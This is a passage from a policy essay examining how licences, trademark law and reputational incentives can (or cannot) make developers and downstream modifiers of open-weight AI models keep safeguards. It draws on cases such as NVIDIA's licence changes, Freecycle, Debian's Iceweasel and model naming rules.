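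The clause was also very broad. The hospital that weakened M's refusals by accident could have lost its licence without knowing it, and so could a company that replaced NVIDIA's filter with a better one. NVIDIA's October 2025 version let users keep their rights if they had "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This helped the company with the better filter, but the licence did not specify who would judge whether two guardrails were similar. The change did not help the stranger, who had removed the guardrail without replacing it.

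NVIDIA's December 2025 licence for Nemotron, a family of language models, omits the guardrail clause that had discouraged people from disabling safeguards. It also omits the requirement to follow the company's separate terms on trustworthy AI, and it makes the previously revocable grant irrevocable. Users still lose their rights if they sue anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, but this is the only ground for termination that remains.

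NVIDIA's open model agreement of April 2026 has no guardrail clause either. In May the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use OpenMDW-1.1 for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron. NVIDIA released *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) under that licence in August.

The licence texts don't explain why NVIDIA removed the guardrail clause. In the May announcement Kari Briski, a vice president at NVIDIA, spoke of "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models". The Linux Foundation presented restrictive custom licences as part of the problem OpenMDW was created to solve. These are reasons for having fewer terms of any kind, not evidence that the guardrail clause had failed or that NVIDIA had stopped caring about safeguards.

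NVIDIA was more consistent in restricting the use of its name. Its open model licences of April and October 2025, the Nemotron licence and the 2026 agreement all withhold permission to use its trademarks, except to describe where the model came from.

Google made a similar move with Gemma in April 2026. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new models would be the first in the family under Apache 2.0, and gave autonomy, control and clarity as the reasons. Autonomy meant the freedom to build on the models, and control meant the ability to run them privately on one's own machines. People could already do both with earlier versions, within the limits of the old terms. Clarity, the reason that bears most directly on the licence, meant that developers would know their rights without having "to navigate prescriptive terms of service". The announcement doesn't discuss what would happen to the old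 list of forbidden uses. Many people who published derivatives of Gemma had replaced Google's terms with Apache 2.0 before Google did.

The Chinese company DeepSeek switched licences earlier. McDuff and colleagues report that it released its V3 model with use restrictions and its later R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. They cite no reason from the company, but suggest that developers who switch are struggling with the uncertainty of restrictions that no court has tested.

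Licence changes have not all gone the same way. Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL to an open source licence and then back. But a developer that wants others to build on its model has a commercial reason to avoid unusual terms, because a company choosing between two similar models may well take the one its lawyers can approve faster.

### Can such a licence work if nobody sues?

Supporters of RAILs also argue that developers can use a licence to say what they consider unacceptable, and that many people will respect that without the threat of a lawsuit. One developer interviewed for the 2024 study by McDuff and colleagues wanted to make people think about responsible use. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* similarly presents the licence as one part of a wider system that includes ethical charters and published documentation for each model.

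Some evidence suggests that a shared norm has formed. McDuff and colleagues found in 2025 that the restrictions in different developers' licences overlapped heavily, sometimes word for word. They had also put a licence generator online, with ten compulsory restrictions and fifteen optional ones, and people used it to create 308 licences in fourteen months with little publicity. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation has said it prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical uses.

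Terms can also influence people without a court case. Midjourney, which runs an image generator as an online service, once warned in its terms that it would seek money from users if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company anything. Researchers studying whether image generators reproduce protected works complained that the wording discouraged such research, and Midjourney removed it. This supports the view that unenforced terms can change behaviour, but these researchers were acting in good faith, and a fraudster has much less reason to care about the terms.

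Critics doubt that the drafters of these licences seriously intended to stop anyone. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, thought the terms could have done more to go after unethical uses, and wondered how much of their purpose was simply to express concern. The Stable Diffusion licence is hard to defend as merely an expression of concern, because its preamble gives enforcement against misuse as the reason for including the restrictions.

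The critics' more serious worry is that the terms take the place of better safeguards. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the effects of open models in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to its guides for responsible use and to the high-risk uses that Llama 2's policy prohibits. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to take such assurances at face value. They would prefer legislation against harmful uses, and want developers to work harder on technical measures. They also found that models don't refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice even where the developer's terms restrict such advice. If a developer hasn't trained its model to follow its own terms, users may reasonably wonder how much those terms matter to the developer.

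Companies also weaken the norm by mixing it with their commercial interests. Several have terms that ban fraud and harassment but also forbid using a model's output to train a competitor. Henderson and Lemley consider the restrictions on competition bad policy and think courts are less likely to uphold them. A programmer who learns to ignore those restrictions may take the rest of the terms less seriously.

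McDuff and colleagues warn that without better ways to track compliance, people may become cynical about the licences and break them more often. An unenforced norm can last if most people visibly follow it, but hardly anyone can see whether others comply with use restrictions.

Developers have been free to ignore breaches of their own lists of forbidden uses, but a law can require them to enforce a licence term. Under California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, certain AI providers must contractually require licensees to keep a system's ability to put hidden labels in the content it generates. A provider that knows a licensee has removed that ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

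Without a law or a realistic prospect of a lawsuit, a RAIL does little that published guidance couldn't do. Microsoft releases its Phi models under an open source licence and separately asks users to obey the law and take care in high-risk settings. The laboratory could do the same with M and avoid the legal uncertainty, but distributors would then have no duty to pass on the list of forbidden uses. That duty at least makes honest distributors tell the next person what the developer objects to. It has some value when one model is built from another, since most derivatives keep the original model's licence. But most people who use an application never see the model's licence, though they may well see its name.

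## What can the owner of a name forbid?

Trademark rights bind people who never agreed to a licence, and they apply whether or not copyright protects a model's weights. However, they cover much less than a licence does. The laboratory can object if someone uses the name M in a way likely to confuse people about who made or endorses a model, but trademark rights give it no control over what the model does.

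Mitchell explains this with a computer mouse. If Logitech sells one that breaks after a week, its reputation suffers, but nobody has infringed a trademark. If another company puts Logitech's name on a mouse, that is infringement even if the mouse is excellent. By the same logic, the laboratory could object if a stranger passed off a safer version of M as the laboratory's own work, but not if the stranger released a dangerous version under a clearly different name.

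American courts weigh several factors to decide whether confusion is likely. Federal courts in California and nearby states use a list from a 1979 case about two brands of motorboat. It includes how similar the names are, how closely related the products are, how much care buyers take, whether the newcomer meant to mislead, and whether any buyers have actually been confused. M2 is the same kind of product as M, appears on the same site and has a name that looks like the next version of M. The stranger's best defence is probably that people look at a model's page before downloading it, and can see there that the laboratory's account didn't publish M2.

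The stranger may also use the name in a true statement, such as "fine-tuned from M", with or without permission. A contributor to a Debian mailing list made this point in 2004, in *Mozilla Firefox's icon and trademark*, and gave "Based on the Mozilla Firefox code" as a perfectly legitimate way to describe a changed browser. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, was stricter at the time. Its policy, quoted in Hearn (2005), told people who had made significant changes not to write "based on Mozilla Firefox" and suggested "based on Mozilla technology". Mozilla now accepts commercial uses limited to "a truthful and descriptive reference". A trademark policy doesn't extend the owner's rights over people who never agreed to it.

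A trademark owner also has limited power over search terms and criticism. In 2011 a federal appeals court sided with a software company that had bought a competitor's trademark as a keyword for search advertising, because it thought confusion was unlikely. The laboratory might therefore have trouble stopping a stranger from listing M among a model's tags. The same court had earlier ruled against the Freecycle Network, a non-profit whose local groups help people give away unwanted things. The network wanted to stop a critic, Tim Oey, from encouraging people to use "freecycle" as an ordinary word. According to Stanford CIS (2007), a research centre at Stanford's law school, the court held that federal trademark law doesn't prevent anyone from expressing such an opinion.

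### Losing a name by lending it

An owner may let other people use a trademark, but has to keep some control over the quality of what they offer under it. Lawyers call licensing without that control "naked licensing", and an owner who does it can lose the right to stop anyone from using the name, as the Freecycle Network did.

In October 2003 Lisanne Abraham started a group in Sunnyvale, California, without the network's knowledge, and asked its founder, Deron Beal, for a logo. Beal emailed back that she could take one from the website, but added, "just don't use it for commercial purposes". Neither side wrote to the other about the trademarks again until November 2005, when the network ordered the group to stop using them. Yahoo, which hosted the group, shut it down three weeks later at the network's request. The group sued, arguing that the network had no trademark rights left to enforce.

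The appeals court agreed. Callahan (2010), in *FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network*, wrote the opinion, which turns on three questions:

- Did the network have a contractual right to inspect and supervise the group?
- If not, did it control the quality of the group's services in practice?
- If not, could it reasonably rely on the group to keep up the quality by itself?

Beal's email included no right to inspect and no way to end the permission. The network had a rule, "Keep it Free, Legal and Appropriate for All Ages", but local groups didn't have to adopt it and interpreted it in different ways. The ban on commercial use didn't count as control because it didn't concern the quality of a group's services. Courts have allowed an owner to rely on a licensee to maintain quality where the two had a close working relationship, for example one of eight years. Even then, the court wanted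 some other sign of control.

If a laboratory let people call their derivatives M and only asked them to follow a voluntary safety guide, the guide would look much like Freecycle's rules. A list of forbidden uses might not help either, since it governs how people use a model, not how well it is made. Freecycle also argued that it needed less control because its services weren't dangerous. Callahan didn't decide that point, because Freecycle had exercised no control at all, but accepted that the amount of inspection required varies. An owner that lends its name to models that could help with weapons or fraud may well have to inspect more than most.

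*Ninth Circuit Ignores the Law Again*, a post on the blog Property, intangible, criticizes the ruling. It argues that under the federal statute an owner abandons a trademark only when the mark loses its significance, meaning that people no longer take the name as a sign of where a product comes from. The Ninth Circuit required no evidence of that, but another federal appeals court did in *Exxon v. Oxxford Clothes* (1997). An anonymous commenter replied that the trial record showed thousands of groups using the Freecycle name without any inspection, though the appeals court based its decision on just one. Because the courts disagree, a laboratory might keep its name in Texas and lose it in California on the same facts.

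A permissive licence doesn't cause this problem by itself. Apache 2.0 doesn't license the name, so the stranger who uploads M2 is using the name without permission, not under a bad licence from the laboratory. The laboratory also doesn't have to pursue every such person. The *Exxon* court held that failing to pursue infringers doesn't prove that a mark has lost its significance, though it may weaken the mark. Mitchell thinks that owners who claim they must attack every use are usually lazy or want an excuse to be aggressive. The laboratory can therefore leave an honestly labelled "M-uncensored" alone without giving up its rights.

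An owner who lets others use a trademark and then doesn't check on them risks losing it. *Trademark Licenses* (2011), by the law firm Sills Cummis & Gross, advises owners to get inspection and termination rights in writing, and then to enforce the standard. An owner who has already given permission without such terms may still save the trademark by starting to exercise real control.

### Firefox becomes Iceweasel

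Mozilla kept tight control of its name, and its dispute with Debian shows what such control gets an owner. Debian is a free operating system based on Linux. Its volunteers collect other people's programs, including Firefox, and adjust them to work together. Firefox's open source licence allowed the changes, but Mozilla had separate rules for anyone who wanted to keep the Firefox name.

Willis (2016), in *The end of the Iceweasel Age*, traces Debian's dispute with Mozilla to 2004. Distributors needed Mozilla's approval for their modifications, and could use the logo only if they did not change features such as the search engines and folder structure. The copyright licence on the logo files also banned changes to them. Debian includes only free software in its system, so it left the logo out but kept the Firefox name. Its volunteers thought that Gervase Markham of Mozilla had agreed to this.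 A Mozilla representative later said that, as far as they knew, nobody had approved the arrangement.

In 2006 Mike Connor of Mozilla told Debian that it had to submit its changes for approval to keep using the Firefox name. InternetNews' *Firefox Not Really Free?* quotes his emails, in which he also ruled out using the name without the logo: "Either use the trademarked logos and name together or don't." Eric Dorland, who packaged Firefox for Debian, asked him to wait until after Debian's next big release, but Connor refused.

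Debian might have negotiated permission for itself, but Branden Robinson, its leader at the time of the earlier discussions, had opposed this because Debian's guidelines forbid rights that apply only to Debian and don't pass to its users. The conflict is difficult to settle because, under trademark law, owners are expected to control who uses their names, while Debian wanted only permissions that could pass to anyone.

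Debian therefore renamed Firefox to Iceweasel in November 2006, and Mozilla's email program Thunderbird became Icedove. The browser hardly changed. In *Facts about Debian and Mozilla® Firefox®* (2006), Mike Hommey, who helped maintain the package and blogs as glandium, answered a claim that Debian had sent Mozilla patches of 100,000 lines. He counted 2,654 lines of differences in one version, excluding Debian's own scripts, icons and search plug-ins and some automatically generated code. Some of these differences made the browser update through Debian's own system or run on processors that Mozilla didn't support. Hommey wrote that Iceweasel would be Firefox with different branding.

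He also pointed out that Ubuntu, another Linux system, made the same changes plus more of its own and still called the browser Firefox. The two programs were nearly identical but had different names because only one distributor had reached an agreement with Mozilla. A user could have learned very little about their quality from the difference in names.

Mozilla did gain some influence over Debian's version through the name. In 2010, Hommey asked to use the name again, in glandium's *Firefox trademark request for Debian*. He listed 107 changes to the underlying engine, 30 of which Mozilla had already adopted. A Mozilla representative called the trademark "a brand promise" and described ways Debian's browser might break it. Debian planned for the browser to fetch search-engine icons from the web, which would contact those sites without the user asking. Debian's bug-reporting tool collected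 details of people's plug-ins. The browser also couldn't display one kind of animated image.

These objections are about how a product treats its users, and the open source licence gave Mozilla no grounds to raise them. Hommey explained that users could edit the bug reports and said he hoped to add the missing image format, but the talks made no progress for years. Meanwhile, about 100,000 people were using a single version of Iceweasel. A laboratory could use its name in the same way to ask for safeguards, but only from people who wanted the name.

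Mozilla and Debian settled their dispute in 2016. Mozilla had released the logo under a free licence, relaxed its trademark policy, and begun supporting some versions for longer, which reduced Debian's need to write its own security fixes. It also accepted that Debian's changes did not harm the quality of the browser. Connor (2016), in *Bug#815006*, denied that this was an exception and said Mozilla had always tried to allow changes that didn't hurt users' security, privacy or expectations. glandium's *RIP Iceweasel, 13 Nov 2006* announced the upload of Firefox to Debian on 10 March 2016. FOSS Force (2017) reported that Thunderbird got its name back in February 2017.

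Debian got the name back without a formal trademark licence, and Mozilla said it trusted Debian's packagers to use their judgement. This was less casual than Beal's email, because Mozilla had ten years of Debian's work to judge by and Hommey had joined its staff. Mozilla still generally requires written consent before anyone distributes a modified version under its trademarks.

Iceweasel lasted for more than nine years with changes that Mozilla had refused to approve, and Mozilla could not stop anyone from using the changed code once the name was different. The changes were harmless, but trademark law would have treated harmful ones the same way.

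### Names that a licence makes compulsory

Some AI developers do the opposite of what Mozilla did and make people use their model's name. Since 2024, Meta's Llama licences have required anyone who publishes a model built from Llama to begin the new model's name with "Llama". From version 3.1, the rule also covers models trained on Llama's output, even if they contain none of Llama's weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead requires large commercial users of its Kimi models to display the original model's name to their customers, but it doesn't tell people what to call a derivative. The licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, is the MIT licence with this one condition added. The K3 licence, on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, keeps the condition and adds others.

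| | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must display the name | Commercial products or services with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue | The same |
| Does this cover derivatives? | Yes | Yes |
| Exemptions | None | Internal use, and use through Moonshot's own products or certified hosting partners |
| Companies that sell access to the model | No special terms | Need a separate agreement for commercial use if group revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months |

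The K2 clause was controversial among open source lawyers and programmers. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Maffulli (2025) asked members of a licensing mailing list for their views and noted that some people considered the clause incompatible with the open source definition. "Badgeware" is an old term for software whose licence makes users show the maker's badge. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) observed that Moonshot describes K3 as open-weight and no longer calls its licence a modified MIT licence.

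Such rules make commercial sense. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from most copies, but having its name on a popular product brings publicity. Interconnected argues that openness helped Moonshot become known in the United States, where hardly anyone had heard of it. Requiring the name also makes a model's ancestry easier to trace. People who find a serious flaw in Llama can search for models with "Llama" in the name and warn their makers.

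If a license requires people to use the developer's name for their modified models, the name can't also show that the developer approves of them. Suppose a thousand people publish models called "Llama-something". Some have improved the safeguards, some have removed them, and most haven't thought about it. Meta doesn't have to inspect any of these models before they are published under the name, so readers can learn from it only where a model came from, not what condition it is in now. Readers who don't know about the naming rule may reasonably take the name as a sign of Meta's approval. If one of these models causes a scandal, the Llama name will appear in the headlines.

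Under K3's exemptions, a product that runs K3 through one of Moonshot's certified partners doesn't have to tell customers that it uses Kimi, but a product of the same size that runs its own altered copy does. This is odd because, whatever certification involves, Moonshot presumably knows more about its partners than about companies it has never dealt with.

### Could a compulsory name be a naked licence?

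A licence that requires people to use a name also permits them to use it. The display clause does badly on the three *Freecycle* questions. The K2 and K3 licences neither provide for inspecting a product nor set a quality standard for it, and Moonshot may have no relationship with the company displaying the name.

Moonshot would have some good answers. A line reading "Kimi K3" on an app's screen may be a true statement about what is inside, like the name of a processor on a laptop, and people can make true statements without a trademark licence. The clause also applies to few companies because its thresholds are high, though Cursor, a maker of coding software, has used Kimi K2.5. Anyone who argued that Moonshot had abandoned its trademark would face a heavy burden of proof, and under the *Exxon* test would have to show that people no longer associated "Kimi" with Moonshot. Large hosts of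 K3 now have to sign a separate agreement, which Moonshot could use to set standards and carry out checks.

Meta's rule looks riskier. It puts the trademark at the front of another product's name, where buyers expect the maker's name, and it applies to hobbyists as well as large companies. Meta could argue that its list of forbidden uses is a form of control. The *Freecycle* court might answer that such a list is not a standard of quality, or that Meta rarely checks whether people follow it. Meta would have a much better chance in a court that followed *Exxon*, since plenty of people still connect Llama with Meta.

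A developer that lost such a case could also no longer stop people from distributing malicious copies under its name, which is where a trademark is most useful. Mozilla gives this risk as its reason for enforcing its rights strictly, since people have an incentive to put a trusted name on a fraudulent program.

### M2 under each rule

If the laboratory follows Mozilla's example, it tells the stranger to drop the name M2. The stranger changes it to Heron and writes on the page that Heron is a version of M with the refusals removed. The laboratory has no further complaint under trademark law.

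The laboratory would probably lose if it demanded that the page not mention M at all, because the description is true. If it won, Heron would become another model that readers couldn't trace to its parent.

Under a rule like Meta's, M2 complies because its name begins with M. The laboratory could still complain about the "2" if it suggested an official new version, but the stranger could rename the model "M-Free" and still comply. The laboratory would then have its name on a model without its safeguards because its own licence required it.

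Moonshot's rule would not affect the stranger, who has no commercial product with 100 million users. But if a large company built M2 into a popular app, it would have to display "M" there. Millions of customers would see the name of a laboratory known for its safeguards and could not tell from it that the safeguards were gone.

The laboratory could avoid most of this by using separate labels to show a model's ancestry and its approval. It could ask for a plain statement of ancestry, such as "built from M", on every derivative, and reserve the name M for models that it has inspected or that pass a fixed set of tests, as the Kubernetes software project does with its name. Only models called M would then need a trademark licence with proper controls. The stranger would not apply for one, but readers would at least know that a model not called M had not been approved.

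### Finding the stranger and paying for the case

Trademark owners usually need an identifiable person to write to, but Hugging Face accounts can be pseudonymous. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, one pseudonymous account put up a page headed "Kimi K3" that described the model in the company's voice, promised to release the weights "right here on this page", and invited visitors to like the page and sign up for a notification. Moonshot published the weights from its own account instead. Trademark law is well suited to pages like the pseudonymous one, but a plaintiff would first have to identify the author.

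Asking a site to remove a page is often easier than going to court. It can also be quick, but the site may remove a page that the owner of the name had no right to forbid. Yahoo closed the Sunnyvale Freecycle group without waiting for a court, and the courts later decided that the Freecycle Network had no right to enforce the trademarks against the group.

A laboratory that called its model Safe Assistant would struggle to stop others from using those words, because trademark law discourages companies from owning plain descriptions. Mitchell notes that a descriptive name can earn protection once buyers associate it with one company, as "Comfort Inn & Suites" did, but this takes time. A single letter like M would be hard to protect for similar reasons.

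A project's old name can also remain in its files after someone renames it. Programmers often put the name into the commands that other software uses to communicate with the project, and Mitchell thinks the law on copying such names is still uncertain. Models have the same problem. K3's page includes the tag "kimi_k3", and if loading software depends on a tag like that, a renamed derivative may have to keep it to run. The laboratory would gain little by objecting to a word that most users never see.

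Volunteers who repackage models for home computers usually keep the original name so that people can find the models. If the laboratory, like Mozilla, insisted on approving every changed version that used its name, M, it would spend most of its time reviewing files whose safeguards were unchanged, and it might drive the volunteers to use less informative names.

A company also generally has to establish its trademark country by country. In December 2001 Microsoft began suing the maker of an operating system called Lindows, and it brought cases in the United States, Canada and five European countries. An American judge doubted whether Microsoft could claim a word as common in computing as "windows". After two and a half years Microsoft paid $20 million for the Lindows trademark, and Lindows's maker renamed itself Linspire. Few AI laboratories would sue in seven countries over one derivative,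 and a small one couldn't afford to.

The owner of a name can enforce it much more easily against large, identifiable companies. When Amazon's cloud business made its own fork of Elasticsearch, a popular search program, it had to remove the branding of Elastic, the company behind the program, at the outset. Elastic had already sued Amazon for using the name "Elasticsearch" on a cloud service, and Mitchell reports that under the settlement Amazon had to use that name less and its own name, OpenSearch, more. Elastic got clearer labelling, but Amazon was able to keep its fork.

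At best, the laboratory could get a similar result with M2. A hospital looking for M would no longer install the stranger's version by accident, and anyone who chose Heron would know that the laboratory hadn't made it. Trademark law protects those buyers from mistakes about a product's origin. It doesn't protect a pensioner who loses their savings to a letter written with Heron, because the pensioner never chose a model and the fraudster who did knew where it came from.

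## When does reputation make a developer keep a safety commitment?

Trademark law can stop others from passing off M2 as the laboratory's work, but it can't make the laboratory keep its own promises. If the laboratory releases its next model without the safety tests it promised, the Apache licence gives nobody grounds to sue. The laboratory may still keep its promises for fear of losing people's trust. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how much a seller must have at stake for that fear to be enough.

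### What the laboratory stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would keep a promise about quality that no court would enforce. They assumed that managers care only about money, that customers can't judge quality before they buy, and that one cheated customer immediately tells all the others. Under these assumptions, a company that cheats makes a large profit once and loses every customer who was paying for quality.

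Even with such well-informed customers, the threat fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, because the company then has no future profits to lose by cheating. Customers can work this out, so they won't pay for quality at all. Honesty is profitable only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once.

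In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) considers a seller with a good reputation who can either keep doing careful work and earn a premium every year, or do careless work once, keep the saving and leave the market. Careful work is at least as profitable if the yearly premium is at least the saving multiplied by the interest rate. At a 10% interest rate, a developer who could save $1 million by skipping tests would need a premium of at least $100,000 a year to make running them worthwhile.

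That assumes customers always find out. Shapiro also considered qualities that customers may not notice even after using a product, and gave safety features as an example. A lower chance of detection has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If customers notice only half the time, the developer needs a premium of $200,000 a year.

In general, a developer who cares only about money keeps a commitment when

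*p* × *V* / *r* > *g*

- *V* is what the developer gains each year from being trusted to keep the commitment.
- *r* is the discount rate, the rate at which the developer marks down money for each year it has to wait.
- *p* is the chance that outsiders detect a breach and attribute it to the developer.
- *g* is the gain from breaking the commitment.

Suppose people's trust in M's safeguards brings the laboratory $2 million a year and its discount rate is 10%. That trust is worth $20 million today. If a breach has a 50% chance of becoming public, the expected loss is $10 million. The laboratory will pay $3 million for the promised tests, but it will skip them if beating a rival to market would bring in $15 million.

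| Who is tempted | *V* | *r* | *p* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | $2 million | 10% | 0.5 | $10 million |
| The laboratory, if outsiders would rarely notice | $2 million | 10% | 0.1 | $2 million |
| A laboratory that badly needs cash now | $2 million | 40% | 0.5 | $2.5 million |
| An anonymous uploader | $0 | 10% | 0.5 | $0 |

These figures assume that trust would otherwise last forever and that exposure would destroy all of it. Both assumptions tend to overstate the expected loss. If the laboratory expects its reputation for safety to matter for only three more years, the trust is worth about $5 million and the expected loss is about $2.5 million. If half its customers would also forgive it, the expected loss falls to about $1.25 million.

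The laboratory can also lose trust over things it didn't do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will blame it for somebody else's derivative even if it keeps its promise. Breaking the promise then raises its risk of disgrace from 20% to 50%, so keeping the promise is worth $6 million instead of $10 million. The more often people confuse the derivative with the laboratory's own model, the less the laboratory gains by keeping its promise, which gives it a practical reason to object to a name like M2.

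The chance of detecting a broken promise depends heavily on what the laboratory promised. Anyone who downloads M can ask it dangerous questions and see whether it refuses, but outsiders can't see whether the laboratory tested the model before release, or how hard the testers tried. A promise to publish the test questions and results with each release would be easier to check, since anyone could see if they were missing.

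### Where the yearly value comes from

Permissive licensing makes it harder to earn the price premium that keeps a seller honest. Anyone may run M and sell access to it, so competition among hosting companies pushes the price towards the cost of running M. This is close to the case in which Klein and Leffler expect every company to cheat.

The laboratory must therefore earn its *V* from something others can't copy, such as a paid service, consulting work, or investors and staff who care about its record. A company that sells a closed model alongside M may have a lot to lose, while a small group that gives everything away may have an excellent reputation but almost no income that depends on it. The group's members may still keep their promises because they believe in them, but the economic model doesn't include that motive.

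Klein and Leffler also argue that a company can reassure customers by spending money, for example on advertising, that it could not recover if it cheated and left the market. Spending on computers provides little such reassurance, because a laboratory can sell them or stop renting them, but money spent on making its name known is much harder to recover.

Shapiro found that minimum quality standards make reputation more effective. If the law forbids the worst products, a dishonest seller can't cut quality as far, so sellers need a smaller price premium to stay honest than they would if reputation were the only deterrent.

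### Uploaders who can start again

The stranger who made M2 has no reputation to lose, so the expected loss is zero whatever the chance of detection. Even a few dollars in donations, or the enjoyment of annoying the laboratory, would outweigh it. Klein and Leffler avoid this problem by assuming that a company caught cheating can't return to the same industry under a new name, but a person on a hub can open another account.

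In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) modeled what happens when people can change their names freely. Players meet a random partner in every round and decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 point if they cooperate and nothing if they both cheat, but a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a partner's current name.

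If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can punish a cheat in the next round. If new names are free, a player can cheat and come back as a newcomer with a clean record. The group could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everybody. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than distrusting all newcomers until they have put up with a period of bad treatment.

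People protect a good name once they have earned it. Friedman and Resnick mention an eBay customer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the item's price and a request not to leave a negative comment. A company choosing a derivative of M could use the same incentive by accepting models only from accounts with a long, clean record.

That policy would be hard on a student with a careful derivative but no track record. It also wouldn't affect uploaders who don't want the company's trust. 10a Labs found that most accounts making uncensored models had published only one, and people who publish once have little use for a good reputation.

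The busiest uploaders of uncensored models have reputations for removing refusals. Their followers will complain if a model still refuses, so in the formula their *V* is an incentive to break the laboratory's norm.

Friedman and Resnick suggest charging for each new name, though a fee would shut out people who have little to gain from joining. They also propose a certificate that gives each person one pseudonym per community without revealing who they are. If Hugging Face required such certificates, the stranger could remain anonymous, but M2 would stay on the stranger's record there. The stranger could still publish the next model on another site.

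### Sharing a reputation with strangers

A hospital manager who knows nothing about individual developers may judge open-weight models as a group. Klein and Leffler note that when customers can't tell companies apart, one company's bad product costs all of them sales. Suppose a scandal costs 50 developers $100 million in total. If the loss falls evenly, the developer who caused it loses only $2 million.

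Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, treats a group's reputation as the average of its members' past behaviour. The group's reputation matters because outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly. Outsiders could ignore the group if they saw every record in full, but no member would have a reputational reason to behave well if they saw none of it.

Some groups can discipline their members even when customers can't. Tirole points out that a car buyer doesn't know which workers built the car, but the manufacturer does and can fire a careless one. The laboratory can likewise dismiss an engineer who skips safety tests, but it can't expel the stranger from the group that builds on M, because the Apache licence is irrevocable.

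A shared reputation can also stay bad for a long time. In Tirole's model, a temporary rise in corruption makes people suspicious of everyone, including newcomers who have done nothing wrong. The newcomers then gain so little from honesty that they become corrupt too, which confirms the suspicion. Tirole offers this as an example, not a general law. If the first well-known derivatives of M had all lost their refusals, people who later made careful derivatives might get no credit for it and stop making the effort.

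Some experimental evidence supports this kind of persistence. In *Sustaining Group Reputation*, people played a trust game knowing only which group their partner belonged to, and sharing information about members' past dealings made a group's history affect its future more strongly.

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, however, finds that sharing a name can strengthen a member's short-run reasons to do good work, because even the best group reputation is weaker than the best individual one. In the long run, members may still be tempted to rely on each other's efforts. The laboratory's own name is well known, so it would probably lose more than it gains by sharing a reputation with anonymous strangers.

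### When the victim is not the customer

In the models of Klein and Leffler and of Shapiro, the people harmed by bad quality are customers, and they respond by no longer buying. Users can sometimes make a developer change course, as when researchers complained about Midjourney's terms. But a pensioner who loses money to a fraudulent letter written with the model isn't a customer and can't stop buying, while the fraudster may recommend the model to others. The developer will suffer only if somebody else takes up the victim's cause.

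Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, studied a project whose volunteers write software for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. By a 2019 estimate, 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown, nearly always a woman. The project uses the GPL, a copyleft licence that, like a permissive licence, lets people use the software for any purpose.

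The researchers interviewed eleven people, including developers, moderators and users, and watched the project's public discussions. They found that its leaders had set norms the licence didn't contain. The project stated prominently that the software was for ethical uses only. The leaders refused to help anyone make pornography and banned people who asked. One of them explained, "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you."

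The leaders knew this could achieve little. People who misused the software could keep quiet about it. One leader sometimes saw signs of pornographic use in crash reports but took no action, because the reports helped him fix the software. The leaders had considered a filter to block such videos, but expected somebody to remove it. They also feared that users would then move to a fork with no ethical rules and no moderators.

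One participant thought a filter would stop many people, because most of those who want to make such videos have little interest in how the software works. Evidence that developers tend to use whichever AI model is easiest to install supports his view. The leaders may have given up on the filter too soon because they were thinking mainly of the skilled minority who could bypass it.

The project did have a reputation to protect, as outside companies had made clear. After news reports linked the software to pornography, Google removed the project from its search results, GitHub put it behind a login page, and Discord banned some of its members. The leaders published statements, cleaned up old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had required before it would remove the login page. The victims had little power over the project, but these companies could make it harder to find.

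Attribution also mattered. One leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if somebody misused the software, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. The leaders also complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and apparently hadn't faced the same restrictions. If companies punish only the projects that attract attention, a developer can protect itself by avoiding attention.

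Widder and colleagues conclude that the norms had clear effects, but their evidence is mostly what participants told them. They didn't measure misuse, and they chose this project because it had already taken a public stand. Participants also had motives besides reputation: they talked about consent, the law and professional standards, and one judged a video by asking, "would I show my mom?"

### Do users reward careful developers?

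Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of words about safety and governance in its model card, the page of documentation that comes with it. Their paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in word counts (R² below 0.01). If users rewarded developers for taking safety seriously, we might expect the most popular models to come with the fullest safety information.

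Nearly all the models had a card, and 85.0% stated a licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which is a developer's list of forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues didn't count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models because the models' cards and licences don't mention it. Qwen models were 19.2% of the sample, so counting them would have raised the figure to about 40%. There is a good case for leaving the policy out, since a policy that users never come across can't affect a developer's reputation much.

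Chae and colleagues conclude that demand from users doesn't drive disclosure. Their survey supports this, but it is weaker evidence about whether demand drives safety itself. All 500 models were popular, which makes any effect of popularity harder to see, and downloads are a poor measure of use. A long card may also contain little of value. Chae and colleagues complain that many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test. A user who ignores such warnings may still care whether the model is safe.

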